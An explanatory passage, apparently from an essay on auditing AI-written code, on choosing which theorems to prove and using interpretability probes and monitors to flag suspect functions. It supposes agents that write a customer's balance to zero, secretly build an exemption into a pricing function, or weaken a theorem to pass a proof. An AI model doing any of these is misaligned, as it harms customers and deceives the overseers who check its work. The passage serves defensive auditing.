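None of this covers what an agent does without saving any code. An agent with access to the billing database could set one customer's balance to zero with a single command, and `shipping_price` would remain correct. In *Return of the Theorem*, Erik Meijer (2026) proposes that systems block every planned action until a proof shows that it is safe. For the parcel company, a rule might be that no coding session may write to customer balances. Such rules have the same weakness as other specifications, because somebody has to think of them.

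### Deciding what to prove

At $1.20 a proof, proving theorems for 1,000 functions would cost about $1,200. Deciding what to prove takes much more human time, so Lim and colleagues see that, rather than the proving, as the bottleneck. Interpretability can help people decide which theorems to prove.

Suppose a person needs half an hour to check a specification and the company can spare 40 hours, enough for 80 of the 1,000 functions. If 20 functions are flawed, 80 chosen at random would include 1.6 of them on average. If the company chose from the functions flagged by a probe as accurate as Lbath and Amini's, the 80 would include about 2.4. The gain is small, but the probe takes very little compute, and checking the functions with the highest scores first might find more flawed functions.

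Readings from the model that wrote the code could also suggest which property to prove. If the J-lens shows "exempt" or "secretly" while the model writes a pricing function, the auditor can try to prove that the account number does not affect the price (non-interference). A monitor like the one Jiang and colleagues built for reward hacking might catch an agent weakening a theorem, though it would need training on examples of that.

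Interpretability's high error rates matter less here than in an audit that relies on interpretability alone. If a probe misses a function, the flaw may remain, but a false alarm only wastes some of the auditor's time. For example, if the NLA described an exemption that does not exist, the auditor still gets a valid proof that every account pays the same price.
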